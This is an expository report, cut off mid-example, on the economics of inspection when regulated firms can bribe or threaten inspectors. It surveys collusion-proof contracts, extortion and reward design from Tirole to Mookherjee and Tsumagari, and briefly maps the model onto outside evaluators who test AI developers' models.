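# Truthful inspection when regulated firms can bribe or threaten inspectors, and the case of AI evaluators

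## The regulator, the inspector and the firm

In the economics of regulation, the problem of inspection under collusion begins when a regulator hires an inspector to find out something that only the regulated firm knows, such as its production costs. The inspector learns part of the answer. The firm may then pay the inspector to report something else or threaten the inspector into silence, and the inspector may demand money from the firm for an honest report. The regulator must decide how to write its rules and how to pay the inspector without seeing any of these dealings.

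The tools come from mechanism design, the theory of writing rules for people who hold private information. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) applied it to a regulator that has to rely on a firm's own report of its costs. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) added a third party between the two. Tirole called the three the principal, the supervisor and the agent, and found the same roles in many places: a shareholder, a manager and a worker; a government, its defence department and a contractor; a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter. In this report, the principal is the regulator, the supervisor is the inspector and the agent is the firm.

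### Who knows what, who pays, and who moves when

Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2023), in *Regulatory mechanism design with extortionary collusion*, present a compact model of the problem. The firm can make something the regulator wants, and only the firm knows what making it would cost. The inspector sees a noisy signal that narrows down the cost without revealing it exactly. The firm also sees this signal, so it knows everything the inspector knows. The regulator sees neither the cost nor the signal and knows only how likely their possible values are. It pays both the firm and the inspector, who can also pay each other without the regulator observing it.

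The moves come in this order:

1. The regulator publishes a contract. It fixes, for every combination of reports, what the regulator will buy and what it will pay each party.
2. The inspector and the firm receive a proposal for a side contract, a secret agreement on what to report and who pays whom. Its terms depend on their relative bargaining weight.
3. The firm learns its cost, both see the signal, and each accepts or refuses the side contract.
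4. Both report to the regulator, which buys and pays as the contract prescribes.
5. The side payment, if there is one, changes hands.

An example of Tirole's shows how secret payments can make inspection useless. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty, and a production engineer checks a sample and reports the number of faults to the owner, who otherwise sees only that the parts arrive. If the owner could see every payment between the worker and the engineer, a flat salary would keep the engineer honest, because no report would earn the engineer more than any other. The owner could then cut the worker's pay for each reported fault. If the two can hide payments, they do best when the engineer reports few faults whatever the sample shows and they split the worker's extra pay. The reports then carry no information, and the owner may as well not hire the engineer. Tirole treats this as an extreme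 case, since an owner with some evidence of quality of its own could tie the engineer's pay to that evidence and recover part of the loss.

### Hidden facts and hidden conduct

Economists distinguish two kinds of things that a firm can know and a regulator cannot. Adverse selection concerns the firm's type, a fact about the firm that is already settled when it is offered a contract. *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*, a summary of the 2007 award, gives the example of pollution control. Companies know what it would cost them to cut emissions. If claiming high costs brought only lenient treatment, every company would do it, so the regulator has to restrict companies that make the claim to a low level of activity. Moral hazard concerns what the firm does after it signs the contract. For example, a restaurant that keeps its refrigerators cold on the day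 of an inspection may let them warm up the next morning to save electricity.

A regulator often cannot tell whether a firm's costs are low because of good technology or because its manager worked to reduce them. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the 2014 prize, describes a model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole in which the regulator sees the firm's final cost but neither the quality of its technology nor its manager's effort to save money. Suppose one firm would spend 10 without any effort, and its manager cuts this to 8 by working hard. A second firm has better technology and starts from 9, so it reaches 8 with half the saving. The regulator sees a cost of 8 in both cases, so if it pays enough to make the first manager's effort worthwhile, it overpays the second.

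That overpayment is an information rent, which is profit the firm keeps because the regulator cannot see its true cost or conduct. The regulator could eliminate the rent by paying less, but then firms with high costs would refuse to take part, and the regulator would lose what they produce. An inspector can provide better information, which shrinks the rent without driving those firms away. The firm has a reason to corrupt the inspector because an honest report would take away its rent.

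### Evidence, bribes and threats

How much an inspector can lie depends on whether the information is hard or soft. Hard information can be hidden but not forged. For example, an inspector can delete a dated photograph of mice in a restaurant's storeroom, but cannot take one where there are no mice. Soft information is a bare claim, such as "the kitchen looked dirty", which an inspector can make about any kitchen. *Incentives in Hierarchies*, Mookherjee's 2009 survey of this literature, describes Tirole's 1986 model as one of hard information, in which the inspector obtains either proof of the firm's productivity or nothing, and can lie only by suppressing proof. An inspector with hard information can at most threaten to withhold evidence in a firm's favour, while one with soft information can threaten to accuse any firm, even an innocent one. Tirole's production engineer, who can forge evidence,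 and the inspector in Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model can both misreport in this way.

Bribery is a side contract that leaves both the inspector and the firm better off than honest reporting would, so neither needs to threaten the other. For example, a restaurant owner facing a fine of 1,000 offers the inspector 300 to delete a photograph of the violation. The owner saves 700, the inspector gains 300 and the city loses the fine.

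In extortion, one party uses a threat to make the other worse off than it would be without any side contract. For example, an inspector visits a spotless kitchen and threatens to report it as filthy unless the owner pays 300. The owner pays, and ends up worse off than under an honest inspection.

The firm can also threaten the inspector. Suppose that the city pays inspectors a bonus for each violation they document, and suspends any inspector whom a restaurant accuses of soliciting bribes. An owner with a dirty kitchen can then threaten to make that accusation unless the inspector passes the kitchen. The inspector complies, giving up the bonus and receiving nothing in return. The threat works because of a rule that the city wrote to keep its inspectors honest. Mookherjee and Tsumagari find the same problem in their model, where the usual way to learn the true signal is to ask both parties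 and punish the inspector if their answers differ. If the punishment is heavy, the firm can threaten the inspector with it by planning to give a false answer.

For this reason, the regulator must do more than remove every bribe that would profit both sides. Even when the pair have no joint gain left to make, one of them may still be able to take money from the other, depending on what follows a refusal at step 3. Under weak collusion, a refused side contract lapses, each party reports as suits it best, and no threat binds. Under extortionary collusion, each party can commit in advance to making a harmful report if the other refuses. Mookherjee and Tsumagari assume this power of commitment rather than derive it. They have in mind close-knit industries where people deal with each other repeatedly and need a reputation for carrying out their threats.

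### Why the regulator can look only at truthful contracts

A regulator could run an auction, demand audited accounts, negotiate, or send out a questionnaire, but it cannot try them all. Mechanism design makes the choice manageable. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007), following the economist Leonid Hurwicz, defines a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every set of messages. Tax returns and sealed-bid auctions are both mechanisms in this sense. A mechanism is incentive compatible if each participant does best by telling the truth when the others do.

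The revelation principle holds that whatever a regulator can achieve with any mechanism, it can also achieve with one that asks people for their private information and makes honesty their best reply. The proof starts with an equilibrium of any mechanism, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone and a firm of type t sends the message m(t). The regulator can instead ask the firm for its type and, on hearing t, produce the outcome that m(t) produced before. If a firm of type t could gain by claiming to be type s, it could have gained under the original mechanism by sending m(s) instead of m(t), which is impossible because m(t) was already its best message.

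For example, suppose firms overstate their costs by a tenth under some existing rule because that is most profitable. The regulator can instead ask for the true cost, add the tenth itself and apply the old rule to the result, so that firms gain nothing by overstating. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, extends the argument to hidden conduct. A trusted mediator collects honest reports, works out what everyone would have done under the old rules, and recommends that they do it.

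Under the principle, the regulator still has to pay the rent that makes honesty worthwhile, and honesty may not be the only equilibrium. Mookherjee lists the conditions behind the principle: the regulator can commit to a complete contract, communication costs nothing, and the people who report do not collude. An inspector and a firm with a side contract violate the last condition. The theory of collusion therefore needs a stronger version of the principle, in which the regulator looks for collusion-proof contracts, under which the pair cannot gain from any side contract open to them.

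### The regulator alone

An inspector's value depends on how well the regulator would do without one. Suppose the regulator values a single good at V = 1 and the firm's cost is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The firm knows its cost and can refuse to sell.

By the revelation principle, the regulator can ask the firm for its cost and commit to a rule that sets, for each answer, whether to buy and how much to pay. All answers that lead to a purchase must bring the same payment, or the firm would always give the best-paid one. The regulator should pay nothing when it does not buy, since any such payment would raise the price needed to persuade the firm to sell. So if the regulator does not decide by lottery, every sensible truthful contract amounts to a single posted price p, which the firm accepts when its cost is below p.

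At a price of p, the firm sells with probability p and the regulator then gains 1 − p, so the regulator's expected payoff is p(1 − p). The slope, 1 − 2p, is zero at p = 1/2, so the best price is 1/2 and the expected payoff is 1/4. A firm with a cost of 0.2 sells at 0.5 and keeps a rent of 0.3.

A regulator that could see the firm's cost would pay exactly that and gain 1/2 on average. Without this information, the regulator loses half of that gain. Firms with costs below 1/2 keep rents that average 1/8 over all possible costs. Firms with costs above 1/2 do not sell, although the good is worth more than it would cost them to make, and these lost sales account for the other 1/8. A higher price would recover some of the sales, but the regulator would have to pay it to every low-cost firm as well. The even spread of costs is an assumption about what the regulator knows. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study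 a regulator that does not use such probabilities and looks for a policy that works fairly well in all circumstances.

An honest inspector lets the regulator set a different price for each signal. Mookherjee and Tsumagari show that the price after a "high cost" signal is higher than the single price the regulator would otherwise post, and the price after a "low cost" signal is lower. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a "high" signal equals the firm's cost, so a firm with a cost of 0.2 produces one a fifth of the time. The best prices are then about 0.67 after "high" and 0.42 after "low", and the regulator's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.267. After a "low" signal, the firm with a cost of 0.2 keeps a rent of 0.22 instead of 0.3. After a "high" signal, the regulator can buy from firms whose costs were too high for them to sell at the single price.

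With the same numbers, the regulator should pay at most 0.017 per contract for this inspector's honesty. A firm with a cost of 0.2 and a "low" signal gains 0.24 if the inspector reports "high", so it would pay up to 0.24 for the lie, about 14 times the regulator's maximum.

In the AI case, the regulator is the public or an agency that acts for it, the inspector is an outside evaluator who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and the firm is the model's developer. The developer has private information about its type, which is what its model can do, and its conduct, which is how carefully it trains, tests and guards the model. Evaluators depend on the developer for access to the model, whereas in the basic theory the inspector receives the signal even if the firm objects.

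## Setting the inspector's reward against bribes and false accusations

A regulator can stop an inspector from taking bribes by paying at least as much for evidence as the firm would pay to hide it. Tirole derived this condition in his 1986 model of hard information, which an inspector can hide but not fabricate. If an inspector can also fabricate evidence, the same reward encourages false accusations, and the inspector can demand money from innocent firms in exchange for not making them. Much of the later research is about how to prevent both problems at once.

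### How large the reward must be

Suppose an inspector finds proof of a violation, and reporting it would cost the firm 10. The firm would pay up to 10 to hide it, but the inspector may not receive the full value. Cash can become evidence of collusion, so Tirole expects most secret payments to take other forms, such as the jobs that defence contractors give to civil servants they have dealt with. A job that costs the firm 10 may be worth only 8 to the inspector. If secret transfers always lose 20% of their value, no bribe the firm would pay is worth more than 8 to the inspector, so a reward of 8 for the proof stops every bribe.

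In general, let D be the firm's stake, meaning what it loses if the inspector reports, and let λ be the share of value that disappears in a secret transfer. A bribe b tempts both sides only if b is at most D and (1 − λ)b is more than the reward. No such bribe exists if

reward ≥ (1 − λ)D.

At exactly 8 the inspector is indifferent. Economists usually assume that an indifferent inspector is honest, since the regulator could break the tie with a tiny extra payment.

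*Optimal enforcement policies under the threat of collusion and extortion* (Mishra 2005) uses this condition in a model of pollution inspections, where the loss represents the risk that people harmed by the pollution will expose the deal. Tirole's 1986 model has no such percentage loss. Its inspector is risk averse, so a regulator who offers large rewards for evidence must also pay the inspector for bearing the risk of not finding any. Tirole's 1992 version instead assumes a loss on transfers. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) connects the two models by showing that the inspector's risk aversion has the same effect on the contract as a transfer loss, although the size of the loss then varies with the stake.

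The reward is expensive because the regulator passes on to the inspector 8 of the 10 it takes from the firm, whereas it would keep all 10 with an honest inspector. It may be able to recover some of this by paying a lower salary. If inspectors find proof in one inspection out of four, the reward brings them 2 per inspection on average, so an inspector who does not mind the risk would accept a salary that is lower by 2 per inspection. This does not work if the inspector has no savings or if the law sets a minimum salary.

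The regulator can also reduce the firm's stake by lowering the fine. A fine of 5 needs a reward of only 4, but it deters less. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, find this trade-off in a model of shareholders who use an auditor to check on a manager. A harsher punishment raises the bribe that the manager may offer, and so the cost of keeping the auditor honest. The shareholders therefore do best with less than the maximum deterrence, even if nothing limits the punishments they can impose. They benefit from an auditor only if the auditor has good information and the manager has a lot to lose.

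### Why the regulator loses nothing by ruling out bribes

Suppose collusion is weak, meaning that a refused side contract lapses. By Tirole's collusion-proofness principle, the regulator can then do at least as well with a contract that does not lead to bribes as with one that does. It therefore gains no advantage from saving money by paying no reward and letting some bribes happen.

Suppose the regulator sets a fine of 10 and no reward, and the firm bribes the inspector with 6. The inspector receives 4.8 after the 20% loss and reports nothing, so the regulator collects nothing. The regulator could instead set the fine at 6 and the reward at 4.8. The firm still pays 6 and the inspector still receives 4.8, but the regulator now keeps the 1.2 that was lost in the bribe. The firm can no longer gain from bribery, because it would offer at most 6 to hide the proof, which is worth no more to the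 inspector than the reward of 4.8.

The general proof works the same way. The regulator predicts the side contract that the inspector and the firm would choose and writes its results into the official contract. If the pair could still gain from a further side contract, they could have made the same changes to their original one. But the original was already the best they could do, so no further side contract can benefit them. The argument resembles the proof of the revelation principle, with the inspector and the firm together replacing a single firm.

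The principle also makes the bargaining weight irrelevant, because the condition on the reward depends on the largest bribe the firm would pay, however hard either side bargains. At a reward of 8, both a tough inspector and a timid one refuse any bribe the firm is willing to offer. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008) describes the regulator as competing with the firm for the inspector's report, so its reward must exceed any offer the firm could afford. Bargaining weight does matter under extortionary collusion.

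### Outside auditors and tolerated bribes

Kofman and Lawarree also compare two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money and never collude. Using an external auditor can reduce the reward needed to keep the internal one honest. Suppose an external auditor checks a quarter of all clean reports and always discovers the truth, and a firm caught hiding proof then pays its fine of 10. Hiding the proof now saves the firm only 7.5 on average. A bribe of 7.5 is worth 6 to the inspector, so the reward can fall from 8 to 6. If the inspector also pays a penalty of 8 whenever the external auditor exposes a lie, the expected penalty of 2 reduces the necessary reward to 4.

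The regulator must weigh this saving against the outsider's fees, which it pays even when the inspected firms are innocent. It also has to keep paying for checks that never find anything, because inspectors who expect to be checked report honestly. The result also depends on the assumption that the outsider is incorruptible.

The argument for ruling out bribes assumes that the regulator knows what kind of inspector it has hired. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, drop this assumption. In their model, some auditors are honest and others are not, and the principal cannot tell them apart. To deter collusion, the principal has to reward both kinds for refusing bribes, although the honest ones would refuse anyway. Allowing collusion saves the rewards, but the dishonest auditors then weaken deterrence.

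In the running example, a regulator that pays 8 for every piece of proof keeps 2 of the 10 it collects. If it pays nothing, honest inspectors still report and it keeps all 10, but dishonest ones sell the proof and it gets nothing. When half of the inspectors are honest, it keeps 5 on average, so it collects more by tolerating bribes. The two policies bring in the same amount when a fifth are honest. But tolerating bribes also weakens the deterrent, because if half of the inspectors are honest and the rest settle for a bribe of 5, a firm caught violating the rules expects to lose 7.5 instead of 10. A regulator that cares mainly about preventing violations may still prefer to pay the reward.

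### How the reward pays for extortion

Now suppose the inspector visits an innocent firm and can report a violation without evidence. A false report earns the inspector the same reward of 8 and costs the firm 10, so the inspector can demand up to 10 for not making it. The firm has good reason to believe the threat, even without an advance commitment, because the inspector would earn 8 by carrying it out.

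With a 20% transfer loss, a payment of 10 is worth 8 to the inspector, equal to the reward. But Mishra argues that extortion payments lose less of their value than bribes, because an innocent firm has no victims who might try to uncover the deal. If the loss is only 10%, a payment of 9 is worth 8.1, and the inspector prefers it to the reward.

In this example, every report to the regulator is true. Guilty firms pay the fine of 10, and innocent firms pay the inspector 9 for a clean report. Obeying the rules therefore saves a firm only 1, instead of the 10 that the regulator intended. A regulator that judged its inspectors only by the accuracy of their reports would not notice the problem.

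This kind of extortion fails when information is hard, meaning that nobody can forge evidence, as in Tirole's 1986 model. The regulator then has no reason to pay for a report that nothing was found. An inspector would therefore earn nothing by hiding proof in a firm's favour, and the firm can ignore a threat to do so. Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model allows forged evidence but, as Khalil and colleagues point out, excludes extortion by assumption.

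A firm that can refuse to produce also has some protection against an inspector's threats. In many models of regulation, the inspector reports whether the firm is efficient, and an efficient firm receives a lower price. An inspector could threaten to report an inefficient firm as efficient. Mishra notes that such a firm can refuse to produce at the lower price and take its outside payoff. Since it often earns no more than that under an honest report, it has no reason to pay the inspector. A polluter facing a fine for something it has already done cannot avoid the fine by refusing to produce.

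### What asking the firm can achieve

The regulator might ask the firm as well as the inspector, but Mishra shows that this does not solve the problem if payments depend only on the two reports. Suppose the inspector reports a violation. The regulator wants the firm to deny the charge if it is innocent and admit it if it is guilty, so the payments must make denial the better choice for an innocent firm and admission the better choice for a guilty one. They cannot do both, because a firm that gives the same answer is treated the same whether or not it is guilty.

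The regulator therefore needs an independent check. In one of Mishra's solutions, it investigates whenever the two reports differ, and fines the inspector if the firm is found innocent. Both bribery and extortion then disappear, but an imperfect check limits how much the regulator can fine the firm for a violation. Suppose the check is right 90% of the time and a firm can lose at most 10. A guilty firm that denies the charge loses at most 9 on average, so it will not admit to a violation that carries a larger fine. To deter violations further, the regulator has to inspect more often.

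An appeals process can have the same effect. The firm decides whether to appeal, so the process works even if the regulator cannot commit to investigating. But appeals cost the firm money, and a successful appeal may not recover all of it. Mishra finds that this can change which activities a regulator should prohibit. The regulator may do best to legalise a minor violation whose harm exceeds its benefit, in order to deter a worse one more strongly. In other cases, the regulator should prohibit an activity even though some firms gain more from it than society loses.

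Collusion can also fail because the two parties know different things. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort studied soft information in a 2003 model in which the firm knows something that the inspector does not, so the inspector cannot tell how much a favourable report is worth to the firm. If the inspector asks for 6 and the report is worth only 5 to the firm, the deal falls through, although both would have gained from a bribe of 4. Such failures act like a loss on secret transfers, so an inspector can still be of some use even when the reports are bare claims. In the models of Mishra and of Khalil and colleagues, both parties know the same facts when they bargain, so they never miss a profitable deal.

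### Why a regulator may allow bribery but not extortion

Khalil and colleagues study a case between hard and soft information, in which an inspector acting alone can only hide evidence but can also forge it in the firm's favour if the firm helps. For example, a police officer cannot produce a tainted blood sample from a sober driver, but an officer and a drunk driver can together replace a tainted sample with a clean one.

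Their model describes a worker's effort, but it applies equally to a firm that chooses whether to take care. A careful firm gets a good result with probability π, and a careless firm never does. The regulator sees the result and pays the firm if there is evidence of care. A good result proves care, so the regulator sends the inspector only after a bad one. With probability p, the inspector finds proof of what the firm did, and otherwise finds nothing. The model has no honest court or appeals body.

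Suppose the regulator pays the firm 10 for proof of care after a bad result and nothing without it. This would work with an honest inspector, but a corrupt one who finds nothing can help the firm forge proof and share the 10. To prevent this, the regulator could pay the inspector 10 for reporting that the search found nothing. But then an inspector who does find proof can extort the firm by threatening to hide it and collect the 10. Paying the inspector 10 for proof of care as well would remove that threat, but the inspector and firm would then receive 20 together for forged proof, against 10 for honestly reporting that the search found nothing.

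To prevent bribery, the regulator must pay the inspector and the firm the same combined total whether the inspector reports proof of care or nothing. To prevent extortion, it must pay the inspector at least as much for proof of care as for nothing. The firm must therefore receive at least as much when the inspector finds nothing as when he finds proof of care. The regulator can then use the inspector only to catch careless firms, and it pays every careless firm he fails to catch. Khalil and colleagues show that such a contract improves on having no inspector only if p is greater than π.

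They then show that the regulator can usually do better by allowing bribery when the inspector finds nothing. The regulator pays 10 for proof of care and nothing for an empty report, knowing that the firm and inspector will forge proof. A firm that forges proof must give the inspector part of the 10 as a bribe, so it keeps less than a firm with genuine proof. The table gives an example with π = 0.5 and p = 0.8, covering only payments after a bad result and ignoring any loss on secret transfers. The regulator's expected payment when the firm takes care is 5 in every row.

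| Contract | Firm keeps when nothing is found | Careful firm expects | Careless firm expects | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bribery or extortion | 10 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Bribery, with an even split | 5 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Bribery, with the inspector taking everything | 0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

The bribe works as a penalty that falls mostly on careless firms. A careless firm always gets a bad result, so the inspector always visits and finds nothing 20% of the time. A careful firm is visited only half the time, so the inspector visits and finds nothing 10% of the time. A bribe of 5 in these cases costs the careless firm 1 on average and the careful firm 0.5. This difference gives firms a stronger incentive to be careful without extra spending by the regulator.

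Extortion has the opposite effect, because it takes money from a firm that has proof of its good conduct. Suppose the regulator still pays the firm 10 for proof of care, but now also pays the inspector 4 for an empty report. If the inspector finds nothing, the pair can forge proof and collect 10 between them instead of 4. They split the extra 6 evenly, so the firm gets 3 and the inspector gets 7. If the inspector finds genuine proof, he can threaten to hide it, which puts the two in the same bargaining position, and the firm again gets 3.

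The proof of care is now worth nothing to the firm. Its gain from taking care is only 0.9, although the regulator still pays 5 on average. The regulator could have given the firm the same gain by paying it 3 in both cases and the inspector nothing, at an average cost of 1.5. The general proof uses the same reasoning to show that for any contract that leads to extortion, a cheaper one without corruption gives the firm the same incentive, so the regulator should never allow extortion.

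The collusion-proofness principle fails here because the regulator cannot safely replace the bribe with equivalent payments in the official contract. To match the even split, it would have to pay the firm and the inspector 5 each when the inspector honestly reports finding nothing. An inspector who had found proof of care could then earn 5 by hiding it, which would make extortion possible again. A secret bribe does not create this incentive, because the inspector collects it only by reporting proof of care.

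Bargaining power therefore matters again, and the regulator wants the inspector to have more of it. If the inspector can take the whole 10, the regulator gets the same result as if it could prevent extortion for free. If the firm has all the bargaining power, it pays almost nothing for the forged proof, and the regulator gains nothing by allowing bribery.

In the model the firm is risk averse, so if its outside payoff is high, it will not accept a contract that often leaves it unpaid after it has taken care. The regulator therefore has to pay the firm more when the inspector finds nothing. If the outside payoff is high enough, the firm earns the same with or without proof of care, so the threat to hide the proof no longer works.

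### Appeals and weaker rewards

An honest appeals process would change the conclusion. If appeals expose extortion often enough and the penalty is large enough, the regulator can pay inspectors to refuse bribes without leaving innocent firms open to extortion. Khalil and colleagues expect appeals to work better against extortion than against bribery, because a victim of extortion has a reason to complain and a firm that gained from a bribe does not. But they also cite J. S. Furnivall's study of corruption in Burma, where officials tended to regard victims' complaints as malicious.

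Other models assume that honest enforcers exist outside the relationship between inspector and firm. One is a 1999 model by Hindriks, Keen and Muthoo, in which tax inspectors can accept bribes to overlook income or threaten to report too much of it. Khalil and colleagues' model makes different assumptions about outside enforcement, but *Petty Corruption and Citizen Reports* (Angelucci and Russo, 2017) cites both models for the view that a government may have to give inspectors weak rewards and tolerate some bribery to avoid extortion.

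Khalil and colleagues note that in Polinsky and Shavell's 2001 model, which has incorruptible outside enforcers, it is sometimes best to prevent bribery and allow extortion. This can happen if inspectors rarely have the opportunity to frame an innocent firm. The rule that a regulator should never tolerate extortion therefore depends on the absence of such enforcers.

### Using fines as well as rewards

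These trade-offs all assume that the regulator can change only the payments in the contract, or that it takes the fines as fixed. In *Controlling Collusion and Extortion*, Mishra and Mookherjee let the regulator adjust fines so that bribes and extortion, though they continue, don't affect how much firms pollute. A firm decides how much to pollute based on how much more it expects to pay, in fines and bribes together, if it pollutes more.

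They begin with an inspector who keeps the whole fine. Such an inspector has no reason to under-report, but can threaten to exaggerate. A firm can appeal at a cost of L and wins with probability x, in which case it recovers the cost and pays only the correct fine. It gives in to the inspector as long as the extra payment is no more than

L(1 − x)/x.

If an appeal costs 2 and succeeds half the time, this limit is 2. A firm that appeals against an extra charge of 2 has an even chance of paying nothing extra or paying 4 (the charge plus the cost of the appeal), so on average it pays as much as if it had given in. The inspector can therefore extract 2 from every firm, whatever its level of pollution.

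Suppose the regulator wants light polluters to pay 4 and heavy polluters to pay 10, and firms can afford at most 10. If it sets the fines at those levels, extortion raises the light polluter's total to 6 while the heavy polluter's stays at 10, so the extra cost of heavy pollution falls from 6 to 4. The regulator can instead set the fines at 2 and 8, and keep higher fines for even worse pollution so that inspectors can still threaten heavy polluters. Inspectors then extort 2 from each firm, which brings the totals back to 4 and 10. The regulator can recover the extorted money by lowering inspectors' salaries or charging them for the job.

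If inspectors receive only a small share of the fines, under-reporting becomes the main problem. Suppose inspectors keep 20% of each fine, media leaks expose one false report in ten, and the firm and the inspector then each pay a penalty of twice the fine they avoided. Avoiding a fine of 1 saves the pair 0.8 and costs them 0.4 in expected penalties, so they report no pollution. In Mishra and Mookherjee's model, with equal bargaining power, each increase of 1 in the official fine then raises the firm's true expected cost by only 0.8. The regulator can correct this by making fines rise 1.25 times as steeply with pollution and, where necessary, lowering the whole schedule so that firms can pay.

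This approach requires the regulator to know how much appeals cost, how often they succeed, and how the firm and inspector divide their gains, which it may not know. Extortion must also cost firms the same at every level of pollution, or a uniform reduction in fines cannot offset it. Mishra and Mookherjee show that the method still works if firms' private appeal costs differ in ways unrelated to how much they benefit from pollution. They also assume that inspectors are wealthy enough to accept very low salaries or pay for their jobs, which they admit is unrealistic. If inspectors lack that wealth, the regulator can still influence pollution through fines, but it loses revenue.

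Angelucci and Russo make the inspector's reward depend on whether a business reports its own violations. In their model, an inspector decides whether a business has complied with safety rules and may have a permit. Before the decision, the business can report its own failure to comply. If it does, the inspector receives a bonus. Otherwise, the inspector receives a flat payment whether or not the permit is granted. Refusing a permit to a compliant business therefore earns the inspector nothing extra, so even a small risk of punishment makes honesty the better choice. A business that has broken the rules cannot afford a bribe as large as the bonus. It expects the inspector to refuse the permit, so it may as well report itself, perhaps for a small compensation.

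The scheme prevents both bribery and extortion without any check on whether the self-reports are true. However, the government must pay the bonuses, which is worthwhile only if the harm from unsafe businesses is large compared with the cost of the bonuses. The scheme also makes the official's income depend on what the business reports, and a business that can commit to making a harmful report can use that kind of dependence to threaten the official.

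## Writing a contract that survives the firm's threats against the inspector

Mookherjee and Tsumagari show how a regulator can prevent extortion when each party can commit to its threats, and still reach any result it could have reached by tolerating extortion. The one message they add to the contract protects the inspector, even though an honest inspector never needs to send it. The idea of binding threats comes from auction research by Dequiedt (2007) and Che and Kim (2009) on bidders who collude against the seller.

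### What happens when one side refuses

In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's model, the firm supplies a good at a cost of c per unit. The inspector's signal s, which the firm also sees, takes one of a limited number of values, such as "low" and "high". Both care only about their average earnings, so neither minds risk.

The regulator's contract lists the reports each party may send and lets either leave. A firm that leaves sells nothing and receives nothing, and an inspector who leaves receives nothing.

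The model represents bargaining over the side contract with an imaginary mediator, who proposes it before the firm learns its cost and before anyone sees the signal. The mediator chooses the terms that maximize, on average, α times the firm's payoff plus 1 − α times the inspector's. If α is 1, the mediator considers only the firm's payoff. The mediator cannot add money, and the firm and inspector cannot renegotiate the side contract later, although each can still refuse it.

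There are then four possibilities:

- Both accept. They send the joint reports that the side contract prescribes and settle the side payment afterwards.
- Both refuse. Each reports to the regulator independently.
- Only the firm accepts. It sends whatever report the side contract prescribes as a punishment, and the inspector gives the best reply available.
- Only the inspector accepts. The inspector sends the prescribed punishment, and the firm gives its best reply.

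*Consulting collusive experts* (Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, 2020) studies a similar firm and inspector under weak collusion, where a side contract lapses if it is refused.

The 2020 model also shows why researchers have to assume that colluders coordinate their expectations. Suppose the regulator pays the inspector nothing and promises the firm extremely generous terms if the inspector leaves, and both parties expect the inspector to leave whenever the firm refuses a side contract. The firm then refuses every side contract, hoping for the generous terms. The inspector earns nothing either way, so is willing to leave. No side contract takes effect, so the regulator never has to honour its promise, and it does as well as it would with an honest inspector.

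The trick works only because the firm and the inspector hold expectations that serve them badly. People who can arrange secret payments can presumably also agree on what to expect from each other, so Mookherjee and colleagues rule out outcomes that depend on such expectations. In the model with threats, the mediator likewise picks the pattern of behaviour with the highest weighted payoff.

### What a side contract has to satisfy

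For each signal s, the mediator chooses the firm's payoff F(c, s), the inspector's payoff I(c, s), and the joint report r(c, s) that the pair will send. It also chooses t(s), the report that the inspector will send if the firm refuses. The aim is to maximise the average, over the costs that are possible after that signal, of

αF(c, s) + (1 − α)I(c, s).

Mookherjee and Tsumagari impose five constraints:

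1. The official contract must accept the reports. The joint report and the threat can be any reports on its list, or lotteries between them, while F and I can be any amounts of money.
2. The firm must be willing to tell the mediator its true cost: F(c, s) ≥ F(c′, s) + (c′ − c)q(r(c′, s)) for every other cost c′, where q is the quantity that the regulator buys after the joint report.
3. The pair cannot share more than they have: F(c, s) + I(c, s) ≤ T(r(c, s)) − c × q(r(c, s)), where T is the regulator's total payment to the two of them.
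4. The firm must do at least as well by accepting as by refusing: F(c, s) ≥ R(c, t(s)), where R is the most that a firm with cost c can earn if it refuses and gives its best reply to the inspector's threat.
5. The inspector must do at least as well by accepting: the average of I(c, s) must be at least w, the most that the inspector can be sure of earning whatever the firm reports.

The side contract needs the honesty constraint because the inspector doesn't know the firm's cost. If a firm with a cost of 0.2 claimed a cost of 0.5, it would get the payoff meant for a firm with a cost of 0.5, plus 0.3 on every unit it sold. The side contract must give the low-cost firm at least that much for telling the truth.

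Under weak collusion, the mediator has the same aim and the same constraints on reports, honesty and money. The only difference is that a party that refuses the side contract gets what it would earn if both reported independently. This payoff replaces R(c, t(s)) for the firm and w for the inspector. The threat t(s) disappears because neither party can commit to a threat.

The earlier example with a single good shows how much this can matter. The regulator pays the firm about 0.67 after a "high" report and 0.42 after a "low" one. Suppose the signal is "high" and the firm's cost is 0.2. If the inspector reports honestly after the firm refuses the side contract, the firm can earn 0.47 by refusing, so it will never accept less. If the inspector can commit to reporting "low" after a refusal, the firm can earn only 0.22 by refusing, and the side contract can take the difference.

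A firm with a cost of 0.6 would lose only 0.07 from the same threat, and a firm with a cost of 0.8 would lose nothing, since it would not sell at either price. The inspector cannot tell these firms apart, so it may demand too much. The firm doesn't have this problem when it threatens the inspector, because it knows everything the inspector knows. A single number, w, can therefore describe the inspector's position, while the firm's position depends on its cost.

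The mediator proposes the side contract before anyone has seen the signal, but its terms can still depend on the signal. The mediator asks both parties what the signal was and makes the firm pay a large penalty if their answers differ, so both tell the truth. In the model, the mediator can use this method safely because, unlike the regulator, it faces no further side contract in which one party could threaten the other with the penalty.

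### How a fine for mismatched reports becomes a threat

The regulator usually learns the signal by also asking both the firm and the inspector. The firm's quantity and payment depend on the cost it reports and the signal the inspector reports. The firm's own report of the signal affects neither, so it gains nothing by lying about the signal. The inspector pays a fine if the two reports differ, so an inspector who expects the firm to tell the truth will tell the truth too.

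Under weak collusion, the regulator can make this fine as large as it likes. Anyone who refuses a side contract expects both parties to go back to reporting honestly, so nobody expects to pay the fine.

The table uses invented numbers to show what changes when the firm can commit to a threat. The regulator pays the inspector 5 and takes back 20 if the reports differ. The true signal is "low".

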